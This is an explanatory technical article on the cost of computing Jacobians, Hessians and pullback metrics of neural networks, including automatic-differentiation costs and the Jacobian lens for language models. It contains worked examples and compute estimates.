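# The cost of measuring how large neural networks stretch and bend their input space

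## The Jacobian, the Hessian and the pullback metric of a network

A neural network is a function built from many simple layers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as one score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers. After training, the function is fixed, and people can study how it behaves near a particular input. Some small changes to the input change the output a lot while others barely change it, and first derivatives describe this stretching. The response can be nearly proportional to the change, or it can bend, and second derivatives describe the bending.

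A person can work out all these derivatives on paper for a map with two inputs, but a language model reading one long prompt has millions of inputs, and the matrices that hold its derivatives are often too large to store. Researchers therefore compute substitutes that each drop some of the information, so one needs to know the exact objects to judge what is missing.

### What counts as the input

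A network is a map f from n input numbers to m output numbers. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide has three colour values per pixel, so n = 3HW. *Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) uses this convention for image encoders. At the common size of 224 by 224, n is 150,528. The outputs might be 1,000 class scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

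Derivatives are harder to define for text, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies between one token and the next. But the model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a learned vector of length d, the token's embedding. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the input to the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a real-valued matrix with one row per token. One can differentiate with respect to those rows. With d = 4,096, as in the open model Llama-3-8B, a prompt of a thousand tokens has about 4.1 million input numbers. However, a small step away from an embedding generally gives a vector that belongs to no token, so the derivatives describe the model's response to inputs that nobody could type.

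Choosing a smaller input or output also makes the problem smaller. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use one token's embedding at a time as the input and the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token, as the output. A hidden state is the vector of width d that a transformer holds for one token position at one layer. It can also serve as the input, and f then consists only of the layers after it.

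### The definitions

The Jacobian J of a network at an input x is the m × n matrix of first derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. A small input step δ changes the output by roughly Jδ. The Jacobian generally varies with the input.

The Hessian of a single output is the n-by-n table of its second derivatives. A network with m outputs has m of them, H_1 to H_m, and they supply the next term in the approximation:

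f_k(x + δ) ≈ f_k(x) + (row k of J) δ + ½ δ^T H_k δ

That last term is zero almost everywhere for some networks. A ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, is linear on either side of its kink. A plain network of such units therefore has zero second derivatives almost everywhere, as *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) points out. It bends only at the kinks, where second derivatives do not exist. Transformers differ because their attention and normalization steps bend smoothly.

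The Jacobian turns an input step into an output step. To attach a length to that output step one must choose a ruler, a symmetric m-by-m matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, and the pullback metric is then

G = J^T M J

The squared length of an input step δ is δ^T G δ, which is the squared size of the output change it causes, to first order. G is called a pullback metric, a term from geometry, because it pulls a notion of distance on the outputs back to the inputs. When inputs outnumber outputs, as in Szymkowiak and Adamczewski's image encoders, some nonzero steps must have length zero. For the 224-by-224 classifier above, at least 149,528 of the 150,528 independent directions leave the scores unchanged to first order. Such a G is not strictly a metric, but the term is still used in the literature.

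When M is the identity matrix, G measures ordinary straight-line distance between outputs. This can be a poor choice for images, because it compares them pixel by pixel. One alternative compares the features that a standard classifier extracts from the images, but *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) objects that this distance inherits the classifier's weakness to adversarial changes, which are small alterations built to fool it.

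For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual alternative is the softmax Fisher matrix. If the outputs are logits and p is the vector of predicted probabilities, then M = diag(p) − pp^T. For a change v in the logits, v^T M v is the variance of an entry of v drawn with probabilities p. This is zero when v adds the same amount to every logit, because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities. If the output is instead the last hidden state, which the model multiplies by a matrix W to get the logits, M becomes W^T(diag(p) − pp^T)W. In both cases, ½ δ^T G δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the predictions before and after the step δ. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive this for steps taken at a hidden state in the middle of a language model.

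### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two units:

f_1 = ½(x_1 + x_2)²  and  f_2 = ½(x_1 − x_2)²

At the input (2, 1) the outputs are 4.5 and 0.5. The derivatives of f_1 with respect to x_1 and x_2 both equal x_1 + x_2 = 3, and those of f_2 are 1 and −1. So J has rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). With M the identity, G = J^T J has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10).

Multiplying G = J^T J by (1, 1) gives 18 times (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 2 times (1, −1). These two directions are eigenvectors of G, and the factors by which G scales them, 18 and 2, are its eigenvalues. The singular values of J are the square roots of these eigenvalues. J stretches lengths by √18 ≈ 4.24 along (1, 1), the most it stretches any direction, and by √2 ≈ 1.41 along (1, −1), the least. The rank of J is the number of nonzero singular values, here 2. The trace of G is the sum of its diagonal entries,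 which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, 20. The Frobenius norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √20, so its square equals the trace of G. Dividing the trace by n gives the average squared stretch over all directions, here 10.

Now draw a circle of radius 0.1 around (2, 1). The Jacobian turns it into an ellipse with half-axes 0.424 and 0.141, three times as long as it is wide. The second derivatives push the true image slightly off that ellipse:

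| Input step | Output change predicted by J | Actual output change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.071, 0.071) | (0.424, 0) | (0.434, 0) |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.305, 0.105) |
| (0.071, −0.071) | (0, 0.141) | (0, 0.151) |
| (0, −0.1) | (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.295, 0.105) |
| (−0.071, −0.071) | (−0.424, 0) | (−0.414, 0) |

The Hessian of f_1 has all four entries equal to 1, so the second derivative of f_1 along the unit vector in direction (1, 1) is 2. Half of 2 times 0.1² is 0.01, which is exactly the gap in the first and last rows. The error is about 2 percent in the most stretched direction and about 7 percent in the least stretched one, where the bending is the same size but the linear change is smaller.

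The pullback metric G depends on how distance is measured in the output space. If the two outputs are treated as logits, the first class has a probability of 98.2 percent. Moving along (2, −1) raises both logits by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change to first order, even though the outputs themselves stretch by a factor of 1.90. With the softmax Fisher matrix as the output metric, G has rank 1, its most sensitive direction is (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), and its one nonzero eigenvalue is 0.353. This eigenvalue is small mainly because the first class's probability is close to 1. With the same Jacobian and even odds between the classes, it would be 5, about fourteen times larger.

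### Three things that share the name curvature

Papers on this subject use "curvature" for quantities that need not agree, and on the small example they visibly do not.

Most directly, curvature means the second derivatives of an output or of the loss, the number that measures the network's error. Both outputs in the example are curved in this sense. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) use the word for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, greatly lowers this curvature.

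The optimization literature also uses "Hessian" for the Gauss–Newton matrix, J^T H_L J, where H_L holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. This matrix is a pullback metric and uses only first derivatives of the network itself. For a squared-error loss (with the usual factor of ½), H_L is the identity. For the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers and language models, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that H_L is diag(p) − pp^T, so the result is the softmax Fisher version of G. Most of that literature differentiates with respect to the weights, but the algebra is the same for inputs.

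The gap between the Gauss–Newton matrix and the true Hessian depends on the loss and the network. If the target in the worked example is (4.5, 3.5), the network's second output is 3 too low. The Gauss–Newton matrix of the squared error is still G, with eigenvalues 18 and 2. The full Hessian also includes the curvature of f_2, weighted by the error of −3, and its eigenvalues are 18 and −4. Along (1, −1), the error surface therefore bends downwards, but the Gauss–Newton matrix, which can never have a negative eigenvalue, gives it an upward bend. The two matrices are equal when the network's output matches the target. According to *Beyond Folklore* (2019), they are also equal for the input Hessian of standard ReLU classifiers. Liu and colleagues show that J^T M J, with M the softmax Fisher matrix, is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence from the model's own current prediction, however much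 the network bends. The same matrix can therefore be exact for one scalar function and approximate for another, so a published "curvature" is hard to interpret without knowing which function was differentiated.

G has intrinsic curvature over a region of input space if the region cannot be redrawn on a flat surface so that ordinary distances match those G assigns. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has no intrinsic curvature, because rolling changes no distance along the paper, but an orange peel does. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, summarize this curvature with the Ricci scalar, which compares the volume of a tiny ball under G with that of a ball in flat space. They show that for a layer with two inputs, each contribution to the Ricci scalar comes from three distinct hidden units, so a layer with only two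 hidden units has no intrinsic curvature.

The worked example is such a layer. Its outputs bend and its G changes from point to point, but its intrinsic curvature at (2, 1) is zero because the two outputs can serve as flat coordinates for the region. When M is the identity, intrinsic curvature requires bending, because if every second derivative is zero throughout a region, G is constant there and the intrinsic curvature is zero.

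### What people use them for

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest eigenvalue of the softmax Fisher version of G as a measure of a classifier's worst-case sensitivity. The measure doesn't depend on a particular attack algorithm, and the paper reports that it correlates strongly with how easily attacks succeed. The paper treats a small value at a confident prediction as a sign of stability, but in the worked example confidence alone shrank the eigenvalue fourteenfold while the logits stayed just as sensitive to the input. In interpretability, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. This method averages the Jacobian from an intermediate hidden state to the final ones over token positions and a thousand prompts, and uses the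 result to list the words that the intermediate state disposes the model to produce. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. For generative models, *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues, 2026) looks for the changes to a prompt's embedding that most affect an image generator's output, and applies different changes to different samples. On Stable Diffusion XL, this reduced the average similarity among five images for the same caption from 0.69 to 0.56, with a slight loss of fidelity to the caption. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, variety increased less, and two rival methods produced more of it.

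All of these computations use forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs the layers from input to output. A backward pass applies the chain rule through the layers in reverse and gives the gradient of one number with respect to every input at once. If that number is a weighted sum of the outputs with weights u, the gradient is J^T u, a vector-Jacobian product. A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, carries a single input direction v forward through the layers. Liu and colleagues need only one backward pass to score how strongly each token in a prompt influences a chosen feature of the prediction, whereas the full Jacobian for their chosen output would take d backward passes.

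## What exact computation costs

A Jacobian-vector product whose vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of J, the effect of a single input number on all m outputs, in one forward pass. A vector-Jacobian product with the same kind of vector gives one row, the gradient of a single output, in one backward pass. Computing the full Jacobian takes n forward passes (forward mode) or m backward passes (reverse mode), so choosing the mode that needs fewer takes about min(n, m) passes.

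For the classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 class scores, that means 1,000 backward passes instead of 150,528 forward ones. A finite difference also gives a column, by running the network once more at a nearby input. But Griewank (2014), in *On Automatic Differentiation and Algorithmic Linearization*, warns that even with the best step size, a finite difference loses half of the significant digits, and no finite difference gives a row.

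PyTorch's *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more*, a tutorial for a widely used deep-learning library, times both modes on a single layer. With 32 inputs and 2,048 outputs, forward mode took 1.32 milliseconds and reverse mode took 12.46. With the sizes swapped, forward mode took 7.99 milliseconds and reverse mode took 1.09. The faster mode matches the rule both times, but the rule implies a 64-fold gap, and the measured gaps are about ninefold and sevenfold. The library runs many passes at once, which reduces the time each extra pass adds on a layer this small.

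### What one gradient costs

This way of counting is useful because of the cheap gradient principle. Under this principle, using a backward pass to compute the whole gradient of a function of n inputs, along with the function itself, takes at most a small multiple of the computation needed for the function alone, however large n is. Kakade and Lee, in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, credit the principle to a 2008 textbook by Griewank and Walther.

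Griewank's survey derives the multiple by treating the function as a long list of elementary operations. Suppose that the derivative step for each operation costs at most ω times the operation itself. Multiplication is the worst common case. To go backwards through v = ab, the program takes the sensitivity of the output to v, multiplies it by b and adds the result to the sensitivity for a, then does the same with a and b exchanged. That makes two multiplications and two additions for one original multiplication, so ω is about 4. Summing over the list gives

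cost of function and gradient ≤ (1 + ω) × cost of function ≈ 5 × cost of function

and n appears nowhere. For a full Jacobian, the same argument gives at most m(1 + ω) times the cost of the function in reverse mode and n(1 + ω) in forward mode.

The factor of 5 also holds for networks with kinks. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation* for programs built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and ReLU units. At a kink, backpropagation still returns a vector within the same factor of 5, but that vector may not be a gradient, because the function may not have one there. Bolte and colleagues also show that deciding whether a ReLU program has a derivative at a given input is NP-hard in general.

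In practice the multiple is smaller. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical library from Google, evaluating a function together with either a JVP or a VJP takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function alone. For transformers, JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives about 2 operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and about 4 for a training backward pass. Half of those 4 compute gradients for the weights, which an input Jacobian doesn't need, so each row of J takes about as many operations as one more forward pass.

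### Better orders than forward and reverse

Forward and reverse mode are two of many ways to apply the chain rule. Crane, Drange and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Vertex Elimination Strategies for Algorithmic Differentiation*, describe the computation as a graph with a node for each intermediate value. Wherever one value feeds another, an arrow connects them and carries a local derivative. Removing a node means joining every value that feeds it to every value it feeds. This takes one multiplication per pair, so a node with three arrows in and two out takes six. Once all the intermediate nodes are gone, the remaining arrows run directly from inputs to outputs and carry the entries of J. Forward mode removes nodes starting from the inputs, and reverse mode starts from the outputs. Every order gives the same J up to rounding, but the number of multiplications can differ a great deal.

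Finding the order of operations that requires the least computation is hard. For a plain chain of layers, the problem is where to place brackets in a product of matrices, and Naumann (2021) notes that dynamic programming solves this if all the matrix entries are independent of one another. In general, some entries may be equal, which allows shortcuts but, as Naumann points out, makes the problem NP-complete. A fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found one. Bentert, Crane and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Optimal Jacobian Accumulation and Minimum Edge Count are NP-Complete*, settled a long-open question by proving that the structural version under node removal, which depends only on the shape of the graph, is also NP-complete.

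On 47 small graphs for which Crane and colleagues could compute the optimum, reverse mode used on average 1.24 times the fewest possible multiplications, and forward mode used 1.63 times. On the eight of those graphs that came from JAX functions, the averages were 1.05 for reverse mode and 2.77 for forward mode. These results are encouraging for reverse mode, but most of the solved graphs have at most a few hundred nodes, while a network performs billions of operations. In general, reverse mode is only proven to stay within a factor of twice the number of outputs, which is 2,000 for a network with 1,000 class scores.

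A narrow layer between a network's inputs and outputs can reduce the number of backward passes needed to compute J. Crane and colleagues analyse a method that starts from a small set of nodes separating inputs from outputs and works outwards, and its guarantee depends on the size of that set. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, reduces each picture to 512 features, which a last linear layer turns into 1,000 scores. Running 512 backward passes from the features and multiplying by the last layer's weights gives the same J as 1,000 backward passes from the scores. The reduction is larger in a language model. Llama-3-8B scores 128,256 tokens, but all the scores come from a hidden state of width 4,096, so 4,096 backward passes are enough instead of 128,256.

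### Two cases in 4-byte numbers

Storage depends only on the shapes of the matrices. The table uses two examples. In the first, the input is a 224 by 224 colour image and the output is 1,000 class scores. In the second, the input is a prompt of 1,024 tokens at width 4,096 and the output is the final hidden state at the last position.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, n | 150,528 | 4,194,304 |
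| Outputs, m | 1,000 | 4,096 |
| One row of J | 0.6 MB | 17 MB |
| J (m × n) | 0.6 GB | 69 GB |
| G (n × n) | 91 GB | 70 TB |
| J J^T (m × m) | 4 MB | 67 MB |
| Backward passes for J | 1,000 | 4,096 |

The image classifier's Jacobian fits in the memory of an ordinary graphics card. The language model's Jacobian would fill most or all of a large accelerator's memory, and storing its G would take a rack of disks. The Hessian of a single output is an n × n matrix, like G, so the classifier's 1,000 Hessians would take 91 TB. The Riemann tensor, which describes the intrinsic curvature of G, has four indices and on the order of n⁴ entries.

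The language model needs 4,096 backward passes regardless of prompt length, because the number of outputs doesn't change. Doubling the prompt length doubles the size of J, quadruples the size of G, and roughly doubles the computation in each pass.

Computing J for the final hidden state at every position multiplies the number of outputs by 1,024, which raises the count to 4.2 million backward passes and the size of J to 70 TB. Nearly half of those entries are zero, because a language model of this kind computes each position from that token and the ones before it. Griewank describes a way to exploit known zeros by recovering several columns in one forward pass, provided no two of them have nonzero entries in the same row. This doesn't help here, because the last position depends on every input, so its rows have no known zeros. Computing only how one token affects all later positions takes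 4,096 forward-mode passes.

### The eigenvalues of G without G

Most of the 70 TB in G is redundant. By the chain rule, J is a product of one matrix per layer, and a product can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. If the signal passes through k numbers at some point and no connection bypasses them, J has rank at most k, and so does G = J^T M J. In the language-model case k is at most 4,096, so at least 4,190,208 of G's 4,194,304 eigenvalues are zero.

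For classifiers with the softmax Fisher matrix as M, *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) proves that the rank of G is lower than the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in 10 classes, G therefore has at most 9 nonzero eigenvalues across 3,072 input dimensions. One dimension is lost because the probabilities sum to one, as *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) also notes. The actual rank can be lower still, but Grementieri and Fioresi found it hard to measure because tiny numerical errors turn zero eigenvalues into small nonzero ones, so they tracked the trace instead.

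One can get the nonzero eigenvalues from a much smaller matrix. Take M as the identity, and suppose that u is an eigenvector of J J^T with a nonzero eigenvalue λ. Then

G (J^T u) = J^T (J J^T u) = λ (J^T u)

so J^T u is an eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue. It can't be zero, because J J^T u isn't. The argument also runs the other way, so the two matrices share all their nonzero eigenvalues. In the two-unit example with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), J J^T is a diagonal matrix with entries 18 and 2, which are the eigenvalues of G found earlier. For any other M, the small matrix to use is M J J^T. With the softmax Fisher matrix of the example it has the single nonzero eigenvalue 0.353, again as before.

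For the language model, J J^T is 4,096 by 4,096, and G's side is 1,024 times longer. The work of finding all the eigenvalues of a matrix grows with the cube of its side, so J J^T takes about a billionth of the work. Multiplying a stored J by its transpose takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, far fewer than the passes that produced J. The program can avoid storing the 69 GB J by computing J J^T one column at a time. A backward pass gives row i of J, and a forward pass along that row gives column i of J J^T. This doubles the number of passes, but the program only has to hold one 17 MB row and the small matrix.

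Computing singular values from J J^T loses precision because the eigenvalues of J J^T are the squares of the singular values of J. In 4-byte arithmetic, which carries about seven digits, singular values below roughly a four-thousandth of the largest are lost to rounding error. A published count of very weak directions may therefore be unreliable if it was computed this way.

Merging classes also lowers the rank of G. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses G to choose a path through image space, then adds up gradients along it to score how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The full method never forms G, but it must solve a system of equations involving G at each point on the path. A variant that needs less computation merges all classes except the target into one. This gives G rank one and removes the repeated multiplications, but it discards information about how the other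 classes differ. Martino and Tschiatschek report that the variant's attribution quality is competitive with the full method's.

### Trading memory for time

Running passes one after another leaves much of the hardware idle, so libraries run them in batches. In an example in JAX's documentation, 128 VJPs took 70.5 milliseconds in a loop and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch, and 128 JVPs took 80.2 and 1.32. Batching was therefore about 20 and 61 times faster, but the model in that test has only three weights, and most of the looped time was probably the overhead of starting each calculation. Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so it should help much less with a thousand-token prompt, where a single pass already uses much of an accelerator's capacity.

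Batching also takes memory, because every backward pass in a batch carries its own gradient through the layers. For the 1,024-token prompt, one gradient takes 17 MB between layers, so all 4,096 take 69 GB, as much as the finished J. Inside Llama-3-8B's feed-forward blocks, the width rises to 14,336 and the same batch takes 240 GB. SOLVAX's *Memory-bounded Jacobians*, the documentation of an add-on for JAX, warns that full batching can run out of memory even when the final Jacobian would fit. The usual remedy is to compute the Jacobian a few rows at a time. PyTorch's *torch.func.jacrev*, which computes a Jacobian in reverse mode, has a setting for the number of rows per chunk. With 64 rows per chunk, the 240 GB falls to 3.8 GB.

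Reverse mode also uses more memory than forward mode. A backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward run, called activations, in reverse order, so the program has to store them, and the memory required grows with the network's depth. A JVP computes its derivatives alongside the values and can discard both as it goes. Griewank therefore prefers forward mode when n and m are similar, as they are for the map between two hidden states of the same width.

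If the activations don't fit in memory, the program can store a few and recompute the rest, a method called checkpointing. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and the hidden states entering them take 0.54 GB for this prompt. A program that stores only those must run each layer forward again before going backwards through it. This roughly doubles the work for a single row of J. But all the rows in a chunk use the same activations, so they can share the recomputation, and with 64 rows per chunk it adds only about 1.6 percent. Larger chunks reduce the overhead further, as long as their gradients still fit in memory.

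### Passes, inputs and the price of a pass

The total cost of an exact computation has three factors:

total cost ≈ passes per input × number of inputs × price of a pass

For the language model, the price is about 2 operations for each of 8 billion parameters and each of 1,024 tokens, or 1.6 × 10^13. This leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another in the attention layers, which adds little at this length. With 4,096 passes, one prompt costs 6.7 × 10^16 operations. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need just under three minutes for it, and about 47 hours for a thousand prompts. (Measured times depend heavily on the software and on which layers the Jacobian spans.)

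The image classifier needs far less computation per input than the language model, but it is run on more inputs. A pass through ResNet-18 takes about 3.6 × 10^9 operations, and 512 passes give J. Computing J for all 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet validation set takes about 9 × 10^16 operations, not much more than one prompt takes on the language model. The same formulas can therefore be routine to compute for image classifiers but infeasible for language models.

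The Jacobian for outputs at every position is the other extreme. Computing it for a thousand prompts would take about 3.4 × 10^22 operations, even if the program skips the later tokens that can't affect an output. According to EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, so that many operations would train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 700 billion tokens.

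The number of inputs also includes every point an algorithm visits. Wang and colleagues steer a language model by moving a hidden state in several small steps, and G changes after each one. At the 8-billion-parameter scale, computing an exact Jacobian would take thousands of JVPs per step. They avoid forming the Jacobian and treat it as fixed from one step to the next. This removes most of the repeated work, but the later steps use a slightly outdated geometry.

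For a trained network and a fixed dataset, there is only one Hessian of the training loss with respect to the parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the full matrix would take 256 exabytes, more than three million times as much as the language model's G. But it is an average over examples, so each new example improves the same estimate, and people can do a large computation once and reuse the result. Grementieri and Fioresi distinguish the Fisher matrices in the same way, since the version for parameters averages over the dataset, while G is specific to a single input.

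Input geometry can't generally be reused this way, because G at one prompt need not resemble G at the next. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many prompts and keeps a single matrix per layer, but that average describes typical behaviour. Measuring the stretching at a thousand particular inputs requires a separate computation for each one.

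## Exact Jacobians between the hidden states of language models

One way to reduce memory and computation is to take exact derivatives of a smaller map. The Jacobian from one hidden state to another, for one pair of token positions, is a d × d matrix, where d is the model's width. In a model of width 4,096, this matrix takes 67 MB regardless of prompt length, while the Jacobian with respect to a whole 1,024-token prompt takes 69 GB. Computing the smaller Jacobian still requires d backward passes, but each pass stops at the layer of the earlier hidden state. Hidden states have the same width across positions and prompts, so a program can average their Jacobians and reuse the result. The Jacobian lens is the best-known measure of this kind.

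### Fitting the lens, step by step

Call the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t h_ℓ,t, and call the hidden state at a late target layer and position t′ z_t′. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues give in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does the following:

1. Run the model forward on one prompt and keep the activations.
2. Choose a coordinate i of the target state. Inject a gradient of 1 at that coordinate, and 0 at all others, at every token position at once. Run one backward pass.
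3. At each layer, this pass gives one vector of length d per position. Take the mean of these vectors over positions. It is row i of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates.
5. Take the mean of the matrices over prompts. The default is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

Most of the saving comes from step 2. A backward pass is linear in what the program injects, so the vector it leaves at position t is a sum over target positions:

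gradient at t = Σ (row i of ∂z_t′/∂h_ℓ,t), summed over all t′ ≥ t

Targets before t contribute nothing, because a later token can't affect an earlier one. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 source-target pairs in which the target is at or after the source. Computing a separate Jacobian for every pair would require backpropagating from one target position at a time, which takes 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 backward passes. Storing the results for a single layer would take 554 GB. The lens needs 4,096 passes and keeps one 67 MB matrix per layer, but it doesn't give the Jacobians for individual pairs.

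Step 3 saves nearly as much. A backward pass to layer 1 goes through every layer above it and can compute a row of each layer's matrix along the way. The earliest layer therefore determines the amount of computation, and the same passes produce the matrices for all later layers.

To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by the matrix for its layer, applies the model's final normalization and computes a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form the lens's word list. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 128,256 tokens, the multiplication takes about 3.4 × 10^7 operations and the scores take about 10^9. The model uses about 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token, so using a finished lens at one layer adds roughly 7 percent to the computation.

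Published lenses can differ by a constant factor. The formula in Gurnee and colleagues' main text is an expectation over source and target positions, but their pseudocode sums over targets and averages only over sources. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to another kind of language model, also sums over targets. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, averages over all pairs. For 128 tokens, summing makes the lens 64.5 times larger. This scales the singular values and the Frobenius norm, so comparing them between two lenses requires checking which convention each one uses. The word list stays the same, because the final normalization removes any overall scale.

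### How much the recipe matters

Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a word that appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. For example, to give the colour of a planet that the prompt describes but doesn't name, the model first has to identify Mars. A lens succeeds if the missing word is among its top k tokens at some layer, and the score combines the results for many values of k.

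The comparison included two older lenses. The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one, which amounts to replacing J with the identity matrix. The tuned lens applies a linear map and a constant offset, trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

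Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 and found that ten were enough to beat both competing methods. More prompts brought modest improvements. Someone who only wants the word lists can therefore use about a hundredth of the compute that the default recipe needs.

The target layer made a small difference. Their default for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the lists. They suggest that the last layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities. Taking the mean and stopping one layer early gave slightly better word recovery than the other recipes.

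Gurnee and colleagues also tried freezing attention. A small change to a hidden state affects later positions by changing both the information that attention moves and the weight each position gives the others. The frozen variant blocks gradients through those weights, so only the first effect counts. This sometimes increased the causal effect of the lens's directions, which they measured by deleting a direction from the hidden state and recording how much the model's prediction changed. However, the frozen matrix is the Jacobian of a similar model whose attention weights don't respond to the input, rather than of the original model.

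All these tests evaluate the lens by the words it produces or by the effect of single directions. None checks whether the singular values of J have converged, so they don't show that ten prompts are enough to measure how strongly a layer stretches its input.

### Measured and projected costs

In an independent test on GPT-2 medium, an open model with 355 million parameters and a width of 1,024, computing exact Jacobians took 22.4 seconds per prompt on a single L4, a modest data-centre graphics card. Each prompt had 128 tokens. The program ran the 1,024 backward passes eight at a time and reached only 12 percent of the card's peak speed. At that rate, 1,000 prompts take between six and seven hours, and they require about 8.2 × 10^16 operations.

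The usual rule of about 2 operations per parameter per token for each backward pass predicts nearly the same total:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per prompt × d × prompts

With all 355 million parameters, the rule gives 2 × 3.55 × 10^8 × 128 × 1,024 × 1,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^16, about 13 percent above the figure from the test. Most of the excess comes from about 52 million parameters in the embedding tables, which these backward passes don't use. With the remaining 302 million parameters, the rule gives 7.9 × 10^16, within 4 percent of the test figure.

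For an 8-billion-parameter model of width 4,096, the same formula gives

2 × 8 × 10^9 × 128 × 4,096 × 1,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10^18

operations, or 90 times as many as for GPT-2 medium. The model has 22.5 times as many parameters and needs four times as many passes. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take just under six hours. If it ran at 12 percent of a peak of 10^15, as the L4 did relative to its own peak, it would take about 19 hours. A ten-prompt lens would take three and a half minutes at the faster rate. Parameter counts grow roughly with the square of the width, so doubling the width at the same depth makes the whole computation about eight times as expensive.

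In the GPT-2 test, the error of the lens's averaged matrix fell as one over the square root of the number of prompts. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 therefore takes ten times as much computation and reduces the error by a factor of about 3.2. In this 24-layer model, the error at layer 4 was roughly four times the error at layer 20, so an equally accurate matrix for layer 4 would take about sixteen times as many prompts. The backward passes are also longest for early layers.

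People have fitted the lens to much larger models. The model card *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents one for Inkling, an open model of about 950 billion parameters that activates only some of them for each token. Its width is 6,144, so a prompt needed 6,144 backward passes, which ran in 96 batches of 64. Each 128-token prompt took 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 accelerators. Two such machines processed 125 prompts each in 18.6 hours, or about 300 accelerator-hours. The default 1,000 prompts would have taken about 1,200 accelerator-hours. The 65 matrices take up 9.8 GB when stored as 4-byte numbers.

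*JLence* computed the matrices on a laptop with 64 GB of memory in about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 13 minutes for 7 billion and 20 minutes for 9 billion. These runs used far less text than the default recipe. The program keeps the activations of the whole text in memory during all d backward passes, which limited it to about 128 tokens on the 9-billion-parameter model.

This computation has to be done only once for each model, because the resulting matrices can be shared. A public repository called *jacobian lens* provides them for several open models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses such matrices to find directions in the hidden state that correspond to words of doubt and certainty, and then estimates from a single answer how likely that answer is to be wrong. It computes its own matrices only when nobody has published them for the model.

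### What averaging loses

The average of several matrices can stretch space quite differently from any of them. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and its Jacobian is diagonal, with entries 3 and 1 in one context and 1 and −3 in another. Both matrices have singular values 3 and 1, but their mean has diagonal entries 2 and −1, so its singular values are 2 and 1.

The pullback metric shows the loss more clearly. With M the identity, the average of J^T J over the two contexts has 5 and 5 on its diagonal, so the two coordinates are equally sensitive. A metric built from the mean Jacobian has 4 and 1, and the second coordinate appears to matter much less. In general,

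average of J^T J = (mean J)^T (mean J) + average of (J − mean J)^T (J − mean J)

The last term measures how much the Jacobian varies between contexts. It can't be negative in any direction, so a metric built from a Jacobian lens can only understate the average squared stretch.

In a more extreme example, Ostrow and colleagues take matrices with the same rapidly decaying singular values, assigned to different directions at random. The mean of many such matrices stretches every direction equally, although each matrix stretches a few directions strongly and many weakly.

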